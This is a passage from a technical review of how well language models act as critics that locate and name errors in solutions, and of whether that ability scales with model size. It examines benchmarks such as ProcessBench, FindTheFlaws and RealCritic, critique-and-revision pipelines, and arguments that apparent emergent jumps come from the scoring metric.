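The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 beats a Qwen2.5 model nine times its size. Its lead comes entirely from the harder problems, where only the older models' scores drop. Only the smallest Qwen3 model still performs close to chance, because it accepts almost every solution. The improvement with size in this family comes from locating errors. The average share of errors located rises from 12% to 55% to 62%, while the share of sound solutions accepted stays between 82% and 86%. Any threshold for this family lies between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but no model in between was tested, so its sharpness is unknown.

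ProcessBench leaves little room for higher scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, already averaged 87.9 across the benchmark and scored 93.2 on its GSM8K problems. Annotators often disagreed about where an error was, so mistaken labels may account for some of the remaining gap.

*Hard2Verify* restored the difficulty in October 2025. It holds 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response, with no short final answer to check. Its annotators also marked a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification. One test repeats the ProcessBench task, and the results give both the plain mean *M* of the two accuracies and their harmonic mean *H*. From these, the accuracies themselves follow:

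*M* ± √(*M*² − *MH*)

For the critics below, the results fit whole numbers out of 158 flawed and 42 sound solutions.

| Critic | Errors located (of 158) | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15 | 21 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 17 | 32 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 16 | 18 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2 | 41 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 36 | 29 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 38 | 35 | 37.3 |
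| Qwen3, 32B | 25 | 37 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3, 30B (3B active) | 58 | 34 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3, 235B (22B active) | 57 | 36 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 63 | 22 | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 78 | 33 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 33 | 69.7 |

Qwen2.5 does no better on this test with a tenfold increase in size, although its F1 on ProcessBench nearly doubled as the models grew. Whether the family improves with scale therefore depends on the difficulty of the test. Larger Qwen3 models don't consistently do better either. The 30-billion-parameter model, which uses only 3 billion parameters for any one token, located as many errors as the 235-billion-parameter model and more than twice as many as the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. With 158 flawed solutions, a difference of about ten could be chance, but the 30- and 32-billion-parameter models differ by more than thirty.

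Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, scores near 60 on ProcessBench. On olympiad proofs, it accepted almost everything, found two errors and scored lower than random guessing would. A very low score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model has no ability to critique.

These scores also depend on the prompt. When the critics instead had to label every step, and the first step they marked as incorrect counted as their answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Qwen3-32B to 31.1, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B fell to 29.1 and 33.3. These changes remove most of the dip at 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the best current score is probably higher, but in late 2025 the test was still far from saturated.

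### Physics solutions and tool-using agents

A more recent test suggests that larger open models can still perform close to guessing when the material is hard enough. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions used to test AI systems. Of these solutions, 107 contain an error. Eight critics, who were not shown the right answers, had to say whether each solution was sound and, if not, name the first false step.

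On average, the critics named the exact step containing the error in 26% of the flawed solutions. Critics that flagged errors just as often but chose steps at random would have managed about 8%. For the verdict alone, where guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, Qwen3-32B averaged 52.8%, Qwen2.5-72B 54.0% and Llama-3.3-70B 59.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 79.5% and Claude Fable 5 84.4%. The two Qwen models were within about one standard error of chance.

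The prompt may have made the weaker critics look worse than they are. It allowed only a short structured answer, with the verdict first and a one-sentence reason last. Models that reason before answering could still work through the physics, but the others had to give a verdict immediately.

The labels are also uncertain. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two AI models annotated all of them through a structured debate. Where both sides named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the 19 solutions where both sides and the final label agreed, the critics' average rose from 26% to 38%. So disagreement about which of two neighbouring steps counts as the first error explains some of the critics' apparent failures, but not most of them.

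The evidence on model size is even weaker for work by software agents. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled each action in 1,000 runs by agents that search the web, call programs or serve customers. A critic labels the same actions, and its first-error score is the share of runs in which it correctly identifies the first harmful action or correctly finds none.

| Critic | First-error accuracy |
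|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 42.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 38.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 40.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B (July 2025 version) | 44.4% |
| Qwen3, 30B, 3B active (July 2025 version) | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 65.8% |

The gains from size in these results are very small, though Fan and colleagues read them as consistent. A 23-fold increase in size adds under five points in the Llama models, and in the updated Qwen3 models the smaller one scores slightly higher.

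This rule also has a higher floor than F1, because a critic that never finds a harmful action gets full credit for every run without one. The agents completed 47% of the tasks, and most of the actions in those runs were sound, so a critic that flagged nothing could score well. The Llama and Qwen models tend to score highest on the tasks where agents succeeded most often, as we would expect if they earned much of their credit this way. The best score, 65.8%, is clearly above what a critic that flagged nothing would get, but we can infer little about the smaller models' ability to locate errors from the flat trend in their scores.

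### Naming the error in medicine, law and code

A step number locates an error without describing it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled five sets of long answers in which experts had described the errors. The subjects include medicine, science, law, programming and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. A critic first gives a verdict, and a Claude model then checks whether the critic described the same error as the expert.

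The amount of work experts put into these questions shows how hard they are. For the medical set, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question on 319 questions, with internet access. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. For the science set, GPT-4 drafted false explanations, and specialists rewrote most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-specialist.

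The table gives, for flawed answers only, the share that each critic flagged and the share in which it named the right error.

| Critic | Medicine: flagged, named | Science: flagged, named | Theorems: flagged, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 24%, 5% | 68%, 31% | 85%, 48% |
| GPT-4o | 48%, 30% | 75%, 41% | 82%, 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56%, 36% | 96%, 53% | 94%, 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79%, 54% | 92%, 65% | 95%, 64% |
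| o3-mini | 78%, 66% | 96%, 62% | 99%, 75% |

Scoring critics only on whether they call an answer right or wrong makes all of them look better at finding errors than they are. In medicine, Llama flagged 38 of 160 flawed answers but gave the expert's reason for only 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 96% of the flawed science answers, but it also rejected 62% of the sound ones. It named the right error in about half of the flawed answers, and that figure is much harder to reach by rejecting everything.

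Even a perfect critic might not reach 100%, because two people can describe the same fault differently. Recchia and colleagues estimated a ceiling by showing a model both the sound and the flawed version of each answer and asking for the first error. Its answers matched the experts' on 93% of the theorem answers but only 74% of the science ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65% in science is therefore only nine points below the estimated ceiling. In medicine, a single clinician named the agreed error 34% of the time, less often than o3-mini and both Claude models. In Lojban, an expert named 87% of the errors, far more than any model. A Claude model did the grading, which could have favoured the Claude critics, though o3-mini still came first in medicine and on theorems.

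These results provide little evidence about scale, because only Llama has a published size. They do show that a curve of verdict scores could look quite different from a curve of correctly named errors for the same models. In science, GPT-4o was close to the leaders when Recchia and colleagues scored verdicts by F1, but more than 20 points behind them on naming the error.

The programming set, Python650, has 648 competition problems. About half are paired with a correct program, and the rest with a program into which GPT-4 had inserted a subtle bug. Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to detect. Llama 3.3 caught 64% of the buggy programs and accepted 71% of the correct ones. o3-mini caught 98% and accepted 97%, about as good as a human programmer. This part of the test was therefore nearly saturated in early 2025, at least for the best reasoning models.

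In a harder version of the task, the critic gets a program and a written argument about whether it works. In the hardest cases, the argument reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason, and the critic has to say what is wrong with the reasoning. Llama did this correctly in 7% of cases and o3-mini in 24%. A second human programmer agreed with the first in only 26% of cases, so the scores may be low partly because a bad argument can have many different faults.

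In this set, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that GPT-4 wrote for the right verdict, which bears directly on Luo and colleagues' reason for scoring only verdicts. Such problems are probably less common in ordinary critiques, because GPT-4 had missed every inserted bug and wrote these arguments only after a prompt implied that there was a bug or told it to pretend there was one. Still, a critic that reaches the right verdict partly by luck will often give a poor argument for it.

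### Whether the critic understands the error

A critic can identify the wrong step without knowing why it is wrong. It can also miss an error in a step that it would get right when solving the problem itself, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) shows. Most of the models tested struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they were given the correct solution. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math often copied the student's mistake into its own corrected version and then contradicted itself later, possibly to force the answer to match. When given the same problem by itself, the model solved it, including the step in question, so a lack of mathematical ability does not explain the failure.

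A critic sometimes misses an error that it is able to detect. In one solution from ProcessBench, (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 is wrongly simplified to *x* + 44. Qwen3-8B approved the step without redoing the sum. Zhou and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity just before it assessed each step, in a direction that they had found to separate rejecting an error from accepting it. This time the model redid the sum and got the right result, *x* + 59. At its most effective, this adjustment reduced by a third the number of flawed MATH solutions that the model wrongly accepted. The opposite adjustment cut false alarms by more than half. When applied uniformly, each adjustment reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, which suggests that a good part of a location score, like a verdict score, depends on how strict the critic is.

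Yeadon and colleagues tested whether critics that had found an error would stand by their finding. They took 82 flawed solutions with wrong final answers and showed each to seven critics again, this time with a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. In 177 cases, the critic had previously identified the exact step containing the error. The critics now passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when the reference answer was correct, but in 98 when it was the solution's own wrong answer.

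Yeadon and colleagues point out that it is not unreasonable to defer to an answer one has been told is correct. But a critic that understood why the step was false would have had good reason to doubt the reference, or at least to report the false step anyway, since the prompt warned that a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Claude Fable 5, which was the strongest critic when no reference answer was given, deferred about as readily as the others, and its flag rate on these solutions fell from 83% to 19%.

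The reverse experiment paired 50 sound solutions with false reference answers. In 199 cases, critics rejected a solution they had accepted when shown the true answer. In 165 of those, they reported the first error at a step in the middle of the working that the annotators had found to be sound.

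## Critiques scored by the corrections they lead to

Another way to score a critique is to test whether it leads to a better answer. One model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, a reviser rewrites it, and a program or a judge checks the result. Nobody has to mark where the error is or grade the wording of the critique.

However, the score measures the critic and the reviser together. A capable reviser may improve an answer without following the critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice, as Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out. A critic can also detect an error but suggest a bad fix, as in an example from *Critique-RL* (2025) where the revision was still wrong. The final score is also a net result:

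final accuracy = initial accuracy + share of answers repaired − share of answers spoiled

### One model as critic and reviser

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same model write both the critique and the correction. The benchmark has 2,093 judged responses to questions from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. About half the responses are right. The critic goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a corrected version from there. Its score is the share of final answers that are right.

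Under this rule, a critic is not penalized for objecting to a solution that got the right answer by luck, as long as its correction reaches the same answer. Tang and colleagues also checked how far verdicts can be trusted by having Qwen2.5-72B critique mathematics solutions with the prompts from CriticBench (Lin) and asking graduate students to assess the analyses. About a third of the critiques with the right verdict had a poor analysis, which either missed the real error or found a fault in a correct solution.

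A critic that approves every response scores about 50% on this benchmark. One that ignores the response and solves the problem itself gets the same score it would have gotten without a response to judge.

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting its own answers | Correcting other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
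| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

All six models scored above 50% when correcting other models' answers, but four of them would have done better by ignoring those answers. These averages combine large gains and losses. Correcting wrong answers added 30 to 45 percentage points on GSM8K and a set of school science questions. On harder science questions, the critics changed enough right answers to wrong ones to lose 15 to 30 points.

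Only o1-mini improved its own answers. Its score on college mathematics rose from 20% when solving alone to 44% after correcting itself, but 20% was half what any other model scored. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because some of its first answers may have been right but in a form the scoring program could not read.

These results don't show whether the ability to critique improves with model size. The smallest open model among the critics has 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Tang and colleagues used smaller models only to write the responses that the critics judged. Even if they had tested small critics, a rise in score with size could have come from better revisions rather than better critiques.

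### Changing the critic and keeping the reviser

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the model size for one role at a time (answering, critiquing or revising) and kept the other two roles at the model family's largest size. They used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. Each answer went through one round of critique and revision.

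The table shows how far the final score moved, from lowest to highest, as each role took on all six Qwen3 sizes.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Answering model | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | Itineraries that meet every constraint (%) | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Highlights of a news story that a summary covers (%) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Cells filled in correctly in a logic puzzle (%) | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
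| PIE | Programs made faster without breaking them (%) | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | GPT-4's rating of how well a new sentence fits a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The critic's size mattered least on every benchmark. This was also true for Gemma 3, and when Qwen3 models with 14 or 8 billion parameters filled the fixed roles. The effect of critic size may be even smaller than it appears in the table, because noise adds to the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores. With 500 problems, the standard error of a percentage can be as high as 2.2 points, so the four-point range on PIE could be due to chance.

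The reviser's size mattered most. With a 32-billion-parameter answering model and critic, the revised answers were worse than the originals in 12 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and reviser size. Yang and colleagues examined 50 answers that the smallest reviser had made worse and found that in 41 of them, the critique was not misleading but the reviser had changed correct parts of the answer. A small model that both critiques and revises can therefore fail because it revises badly, even if its critiques are sound. This may have happened in Saunders and colleagues' study.

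### Why the critic's size made little difference

Yang and colleagues suggest two explanations: small and large models may write critiques of similar quality, or the reviser may not make use of the better ones.

To test the first, they hand-graded samples of 50 critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics on a scale from 1 to 5. On ZebraLogic, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large one's were not misleading (grades 3 to 5). The main difference was that the large critic found more errors. In one itinerary, Ronald's meeting was 15 minutes too short and Nancy's started before she was free. The small critic found only the first problem, while the large one found both.

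This modestly supports the first explanation. If the ZebraLogic figures are each based on 50 critiques, the standard error of the difference is about nine points, so the true gap could be much wider than six points. Grades 3 to 5 also group complete critiques with ones that miss errors. This grouping matters most in Meeting Planning, where an itinerary with one remaining mistake scores zero. Meeting Planning was also the benchmark where the critic's size made the most difference.

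The prompts may have narrowed the gap too. In all five tasks, the worked example shows the critic finding fault with the answer, which probably discourages small critics from approving nearly everything, as the smallest Qwen3 critic did on ProcessBench. The critique in the PIE example is also mistaken, because it faults a program for counting repeated values slowly when the program already uses the faster method that the critique recommends. Critics of every size saw this example, and copying it would make their critiques more alike.

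The second explanation has better evidence. Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on writing tasks, with a model grading the critiques. Larger critics consistently got higher grades, but the texts revised using their critiques were hardly better on average. When different revisers received the same critique, the larger ones followed it more closely and improved the text substantially more. Training can matter more than size, since an 8-billion-parameter critic trained for a particular reviser helped more than an untrained one with 120 billion.

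Revisers sometimes fail even with excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from a model that had seen the right answer. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Detailed feedback still helped. Three Llama models finished 27 to 33 points higher on AIME with it than when they were told only that their answer was wrong. So revisers can benefit greatly from a better critique when the problems are hard and the feedback is reliable.

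### How a very small critic could help

Adding the 0.6-billion-parameter critic raised scores by 4 to 11 points on average, compared with revising without a critique. But in CriticEval, none of the Qwen and Llama-2 models corrected mathematics and code better with its own critique than without one.

A small critic may help because a strong reviser can use its good advice and discard the rest. In the nine cases where a misleading critique preceded a spoiled answer, the smallest reviser followed the bad advice, while the largest ignored it. A critique might also help just by suggesting that something is wrong, which would prompt the reviser to recheck the answer.

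Yang and colleagues conclude that the gain can't come only from the extra computation of a second attempt, because the comparison pipeline also revised the answer. But their comparison does not show that the critique's content caused the gain. Testing this would require two more conditions, one with a generic critique such as "check each step" and one with a critique written for a different answer.

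A test with a similar control found no benefit from the feedback's content. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code models (up to 1.5 billion parameters) either information about the errors in their failed programs or a placebo prompt with the same layout but no relevant content. With four attempts each, the models passed the visible tests in 10 of 40 difficult cases with the real information and in 12 with the placebo. İşcan stresses that this does not prove the two are equally good. Models this small may also be unable to use any critique, so the result is weak evidence about large revisers.

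Another reason to be cautious about the gain is that the tiny critic added about 4 points on CollaboSentGen, more than the 2.8 points separating the best and worst answering models. This suggests that revision without a critique went unusually badly. Yang and colleagues print the prompts for the three roles but not the one for revising without a critique, so the reason is unclear.

The original answers may also have been worse than necessary. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research on self-correction by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, argues that a fair test must start from the best answers a model can give. But the answering model's prompts for Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic each contain a worked example with a wrong solution. The Meeting Planning solution includes a meeting with Emily at 8:08 p.m., although she is free only until 3:30 p.m. A model that imitated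 such examples would make obvious mistakes that even a very small critic could catch.

### From detected errors to corrected answers

Larger critics usually detect more errors, as the ProcessBench results for Qwen3 show. The final score can still stay nearly flat, because detecting an error is only one step towards a right answer. The following calculation shows how much of the gain in detection can fail to reach the final score.

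Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the critic detects. The reviser repairs a share *r* of the detected errors and a share *u* of the undetected ones, which it notices itself or removes by solving the problem again. Then:

share of answers repaired = *w* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *u*]

If a larger critic raises the detection rate from *d*₁ to *d*₂, and everything else stays the same:

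extra accuracy = *w* × (*d*₂ − *d*₁) × (*r* − *u*)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A small critic detects 80 of the errors and a large one detects 160. The reviser repairs half of the errors that the critic detects and 30% of those that the critic misses. It therefore repairs 40 + 36 = 76 answers with the small critic and 80 + 12 = 92 with the large one. The large critic raises the detection rate from 40% to 80%, but it raises final accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

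The next table keeps the same two critics and changes the other numbers, all of which are invented.

| Answers wrong | Repaired if detected | Repaired anyway | Extra accuracy from the larger critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 4.8 points |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.8 points |
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 14.4 points |

False alarms can cancel even these gains. In the first case, if the larger critic also rejected 40 more of the 800 right answers than the smaller one, and the reviser made 16 of those wrong, the two critics would lead to the same final accuracy.

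Real models show similar gaps between detection and correction. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong answers to GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Li ran the detection test only on wrong answers, so this high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject answers in general. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10.1% of its errors and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many errors it had not flagged when asked for a verdict. The third model, from DeepSeek, made only 30 errors in 500 answers and corrected five, which could raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

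How much a critique helps depends heavily on how much the reviser can repair unaided. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with feedback from the model that had planted the errors. The much weaker Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. If we put these rates into the formula and assume every answer is wrong, doubling detection from 40% to 80% would add under 4 points for Gemini and about 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues tested their critics mainly with a 32-billion-parameter reviser, which may have left the larger critics little to add.

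A better critic matters more when all the answers it sees are wrong and the reviser struggles to fix them without help. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, ran tests first and sent only failing programs for critique. A weaker model consistently repaired more of its programs with a stronger model's explanations than with its own. On 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, its repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations by human programmers. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

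Critic size also mattered in *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), which describes a system that uses critiques to improve a model's instructions. Replacing the system's 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion-parameter one cut average accuracy by 9.5 points.

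## Whether the jump comes from the score: theory and measurement

A critic can detect twice as many errors with little effect on the corrected answers, so scoring those answers can hide its improvement. Scoring rules can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported cases of emergence arise this way. Their argument applies well to tests in which a critic must judge a whole chain of steps correctly. It is a weaker explanation for accuracy on single verdicts that stays flat as models grow, which is more likely caused by a bias towards one verdict.

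### How steady improvement can look sudden

The argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so a lower loss is better. As models grow, their loss tends to fall smoothly, roughly following a power law. For a model with *N* parameters:

loss = (*N* ÷ *c*)^α

Here *c* and α are constants, and α is negative. The chance *p* of getting one token right is then:

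*p* = e^(−loss)

Suppose an answer counts as right only if all *L* of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. Then:

accuracy = *p*^*L*

The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. The next table applies these formulas to five-digit answers, treating each digit as one token. The model sizes are those of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but the losses are invented.

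| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance of a right digit | Wrong digits out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.20 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.71 | 49% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.37 | 69% | 1.5 | 16% |
| 175 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

Each increase in size removes about one wrong digit, but the share of fully correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the early part of this curve look flatter. On a 200-question test, the smallest model would get none right about 61% of the time and would seem to lack the ability completely.

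Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and on this measure performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

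Berti and colleagues give three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling in size up to 13 billion parameters, and by 19 points per doubling after that. If the digits are independent, the same conversion puts the chance of getting each digit right at the cube root of the accuracy, or 22%, 43% and 93%. That chance rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so the improvement slows instead of speeding up.

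Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose by giving image classifiers credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly, which made smoothly improving classifiers seem to acquire an ability suddenly. They concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities.

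Part of their BIG-Bench analysis depends on an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes:

emergence score = (highest − lowest) ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

Berti and colleagues object that the emergence score can miss obvious jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used. The measure is even less suitable for critique benchmarks, many of which include only three model sizes per family. With three sizes, a straight line scores 2, while a flat line followed by a jump scores 1.4.

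### A chain of step judgements

Of the ways to score a critique, checking whether it locates an error is the most like scoring multi-digit arithmetic. If a critic must judge all eight steps of a solution correctly, and its judgements are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on a single step raised to the eighth power.

| Accuracy on each step | All eight steps right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
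| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The table assumes that a critic's mistakes on different steps are independent. If the mistakes cluster in a few confusing solutions, the critic will get more solutions completely right than the table predicts. In the extreme case, a critic with 80% accuracy per step judges every step correctly in 80% of solutions and every step wrongly in the rest. Its score on whole solutions then equals its accuracy per step, and the scoring rule adds no jump. Real critics probably fall between independence and this extreme, because some solutions are harder to judge than others.

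ProcessBench is a little more lenient than this model because it requires only the first wrong step. Let *s* be the chance that a critic accepts a sound step and *h* the chance that it rejects the first wrong one. With the same independence assumption:

chance of accepting a sound solution with *n* steps = *s*^*n*

chance of locating a first error at step *k* = *s*^(*k* − 1) × *h*

If the first error is at step 4 and *h* is 50%, raising *s* from 80% to 95% raises the share of errors located from 26% to 43%. The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms on the three correct steps before the error; the critic is no better at recognising a wrong step.

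The largest gain in the Qwen2.5 family came between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the share of sound solutions accepted rose from 35% to 84%. If every solution had seven steps, the formula for sound solutions would put the share of sound steps accepted at 86% and then 97.5%, a gain of about 11 points instead of 49. The rate of false alarms per step would have fallen from 14% to 2.5%, more than a fivefold improvement. The change looks small or large depending on whether one counts right judgements or mistakes. These figures are only illustrative, because the critics gave one answer for the whole solution and did not judge each step separately.

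A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter in practice. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the score people care about is often itself discontinuous. Someone who needs a whole proof checked gets little from a critic that judges 80% of steps correctly. But the jump doesn't show that the smaller critics had no ability, or that the larger ones acquired it all at once.

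Requiring a critic to choose the better of two responses in both orders of presentation has the same compounding effect, though over only two judgements.

### Why single verdicts need another explanation

When a critic gives one verdict per response, its expected accuracy is its average chance of giving the right verdict, so accuracy rises steadily if that chance does. With no chain of judgements, compounding can't explain why all but the largest PaLM-2 model scored close to 50% on CriticBench (Luo). The selection of items may have kept the smaller models near 50%.

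They may also have leaned strongly towards one verdict. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much this would matter. It treats each judged response as giving the critic some amount of evidence that the response is wrong. The amounts follow one bell curve for correct responses and another, of the same width, for incorrect ones. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The critic answers "incorrect" when the evidence passes a cut-off, and the bias *c* is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means that the critic is reluctant to reject. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

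share of incorrect responses flagged = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

share of correct responses accepted = Φ(*d*′/2 + *c*)

accuracy on a balanced set = ½[Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) + Φ(*d*′/2 + *c*)]

| Discrimination (*d*′) | No bias (*c* = 0) | Some bias (*c* = 1) | Strong bias (*c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 62.1% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 57.9% |

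If three models all have a *d*′ of 1, but the smallest is strongly biased, the next somewhat biased and the largest unbiased, they would score 53%, 62% and 69%. On a chart, the two larger models would seem to have gained an ability that the smallest lacks, even though all three have the same *d*′.

A strong bias that stays the same at every model size can also bend the accuracy curve. With *c* fixed at 2, raising *d*′ from 0 to 1 adds 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the next three increases of 1 add about 5, 8 and 10. If discrimination grows steadily, accuracy is then nearly flat at first and turns upwards later. Without bias, the gains get smaller as discrimination grows. Verdict accuracy is therefore not linear in the ability to tell good responses from bad ones, even though it is linear in the chance of a right verdict.

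Publishing the two error rates would help to distinguish these cases. On the mathematics part of CriticBench (Luo), a strongly biased critic with a *d*′ of 1 would flag about 38 of the 568 incorrect responses and 4 of the 568 correct ones, for an accuracy of 53%. Guessing would almost never produce that split. An unbiased critic with the same accuracy would flag about 301 incorrect responses and 267 correct ones, and guessing would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. An accuracy of 53% is therefore very strong evidence that the first critic can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, but rather weak evidence that the second can.

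How researchers extract the verdict can make the problem worse. A critic might give "incorrect" a probability of 30% for every correct response and 45% for every flawed one. If it always outputs the more probable verdict, it accepts everything and scores 50%. If it picks verdicts at random in proportion to those probabilities, it scores 57.5%. Luo and colleagues averaged eight randomly varying runs, which partly protects against this problem. The protection is weaker if the verdict is already settled by the end of the critic's written analysis.

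These calculations show only that bias could produce a jump in verdict accuracy. The two bell curves do not always have the same width, so the table gives the approximate size of the effect but cannot be used to correct published scores exactly.

### Thresholds that continuous scores do not remove

Some apparent jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same kind of data and tested them repeatedly during training. When they plotted the scores on 12 datasets against the models' loss instead of their size, the three models' results fell on the same curve.

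Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and much less training data, never got clearly above chance on any of the four.

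Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. One measure was the probability the model assigned to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, and switching to it had removed several apparent jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models.

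The disagreement is partly about what counts as improvement. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 if each option is right equally often. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as improvement. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so this part of their reply is less certain.

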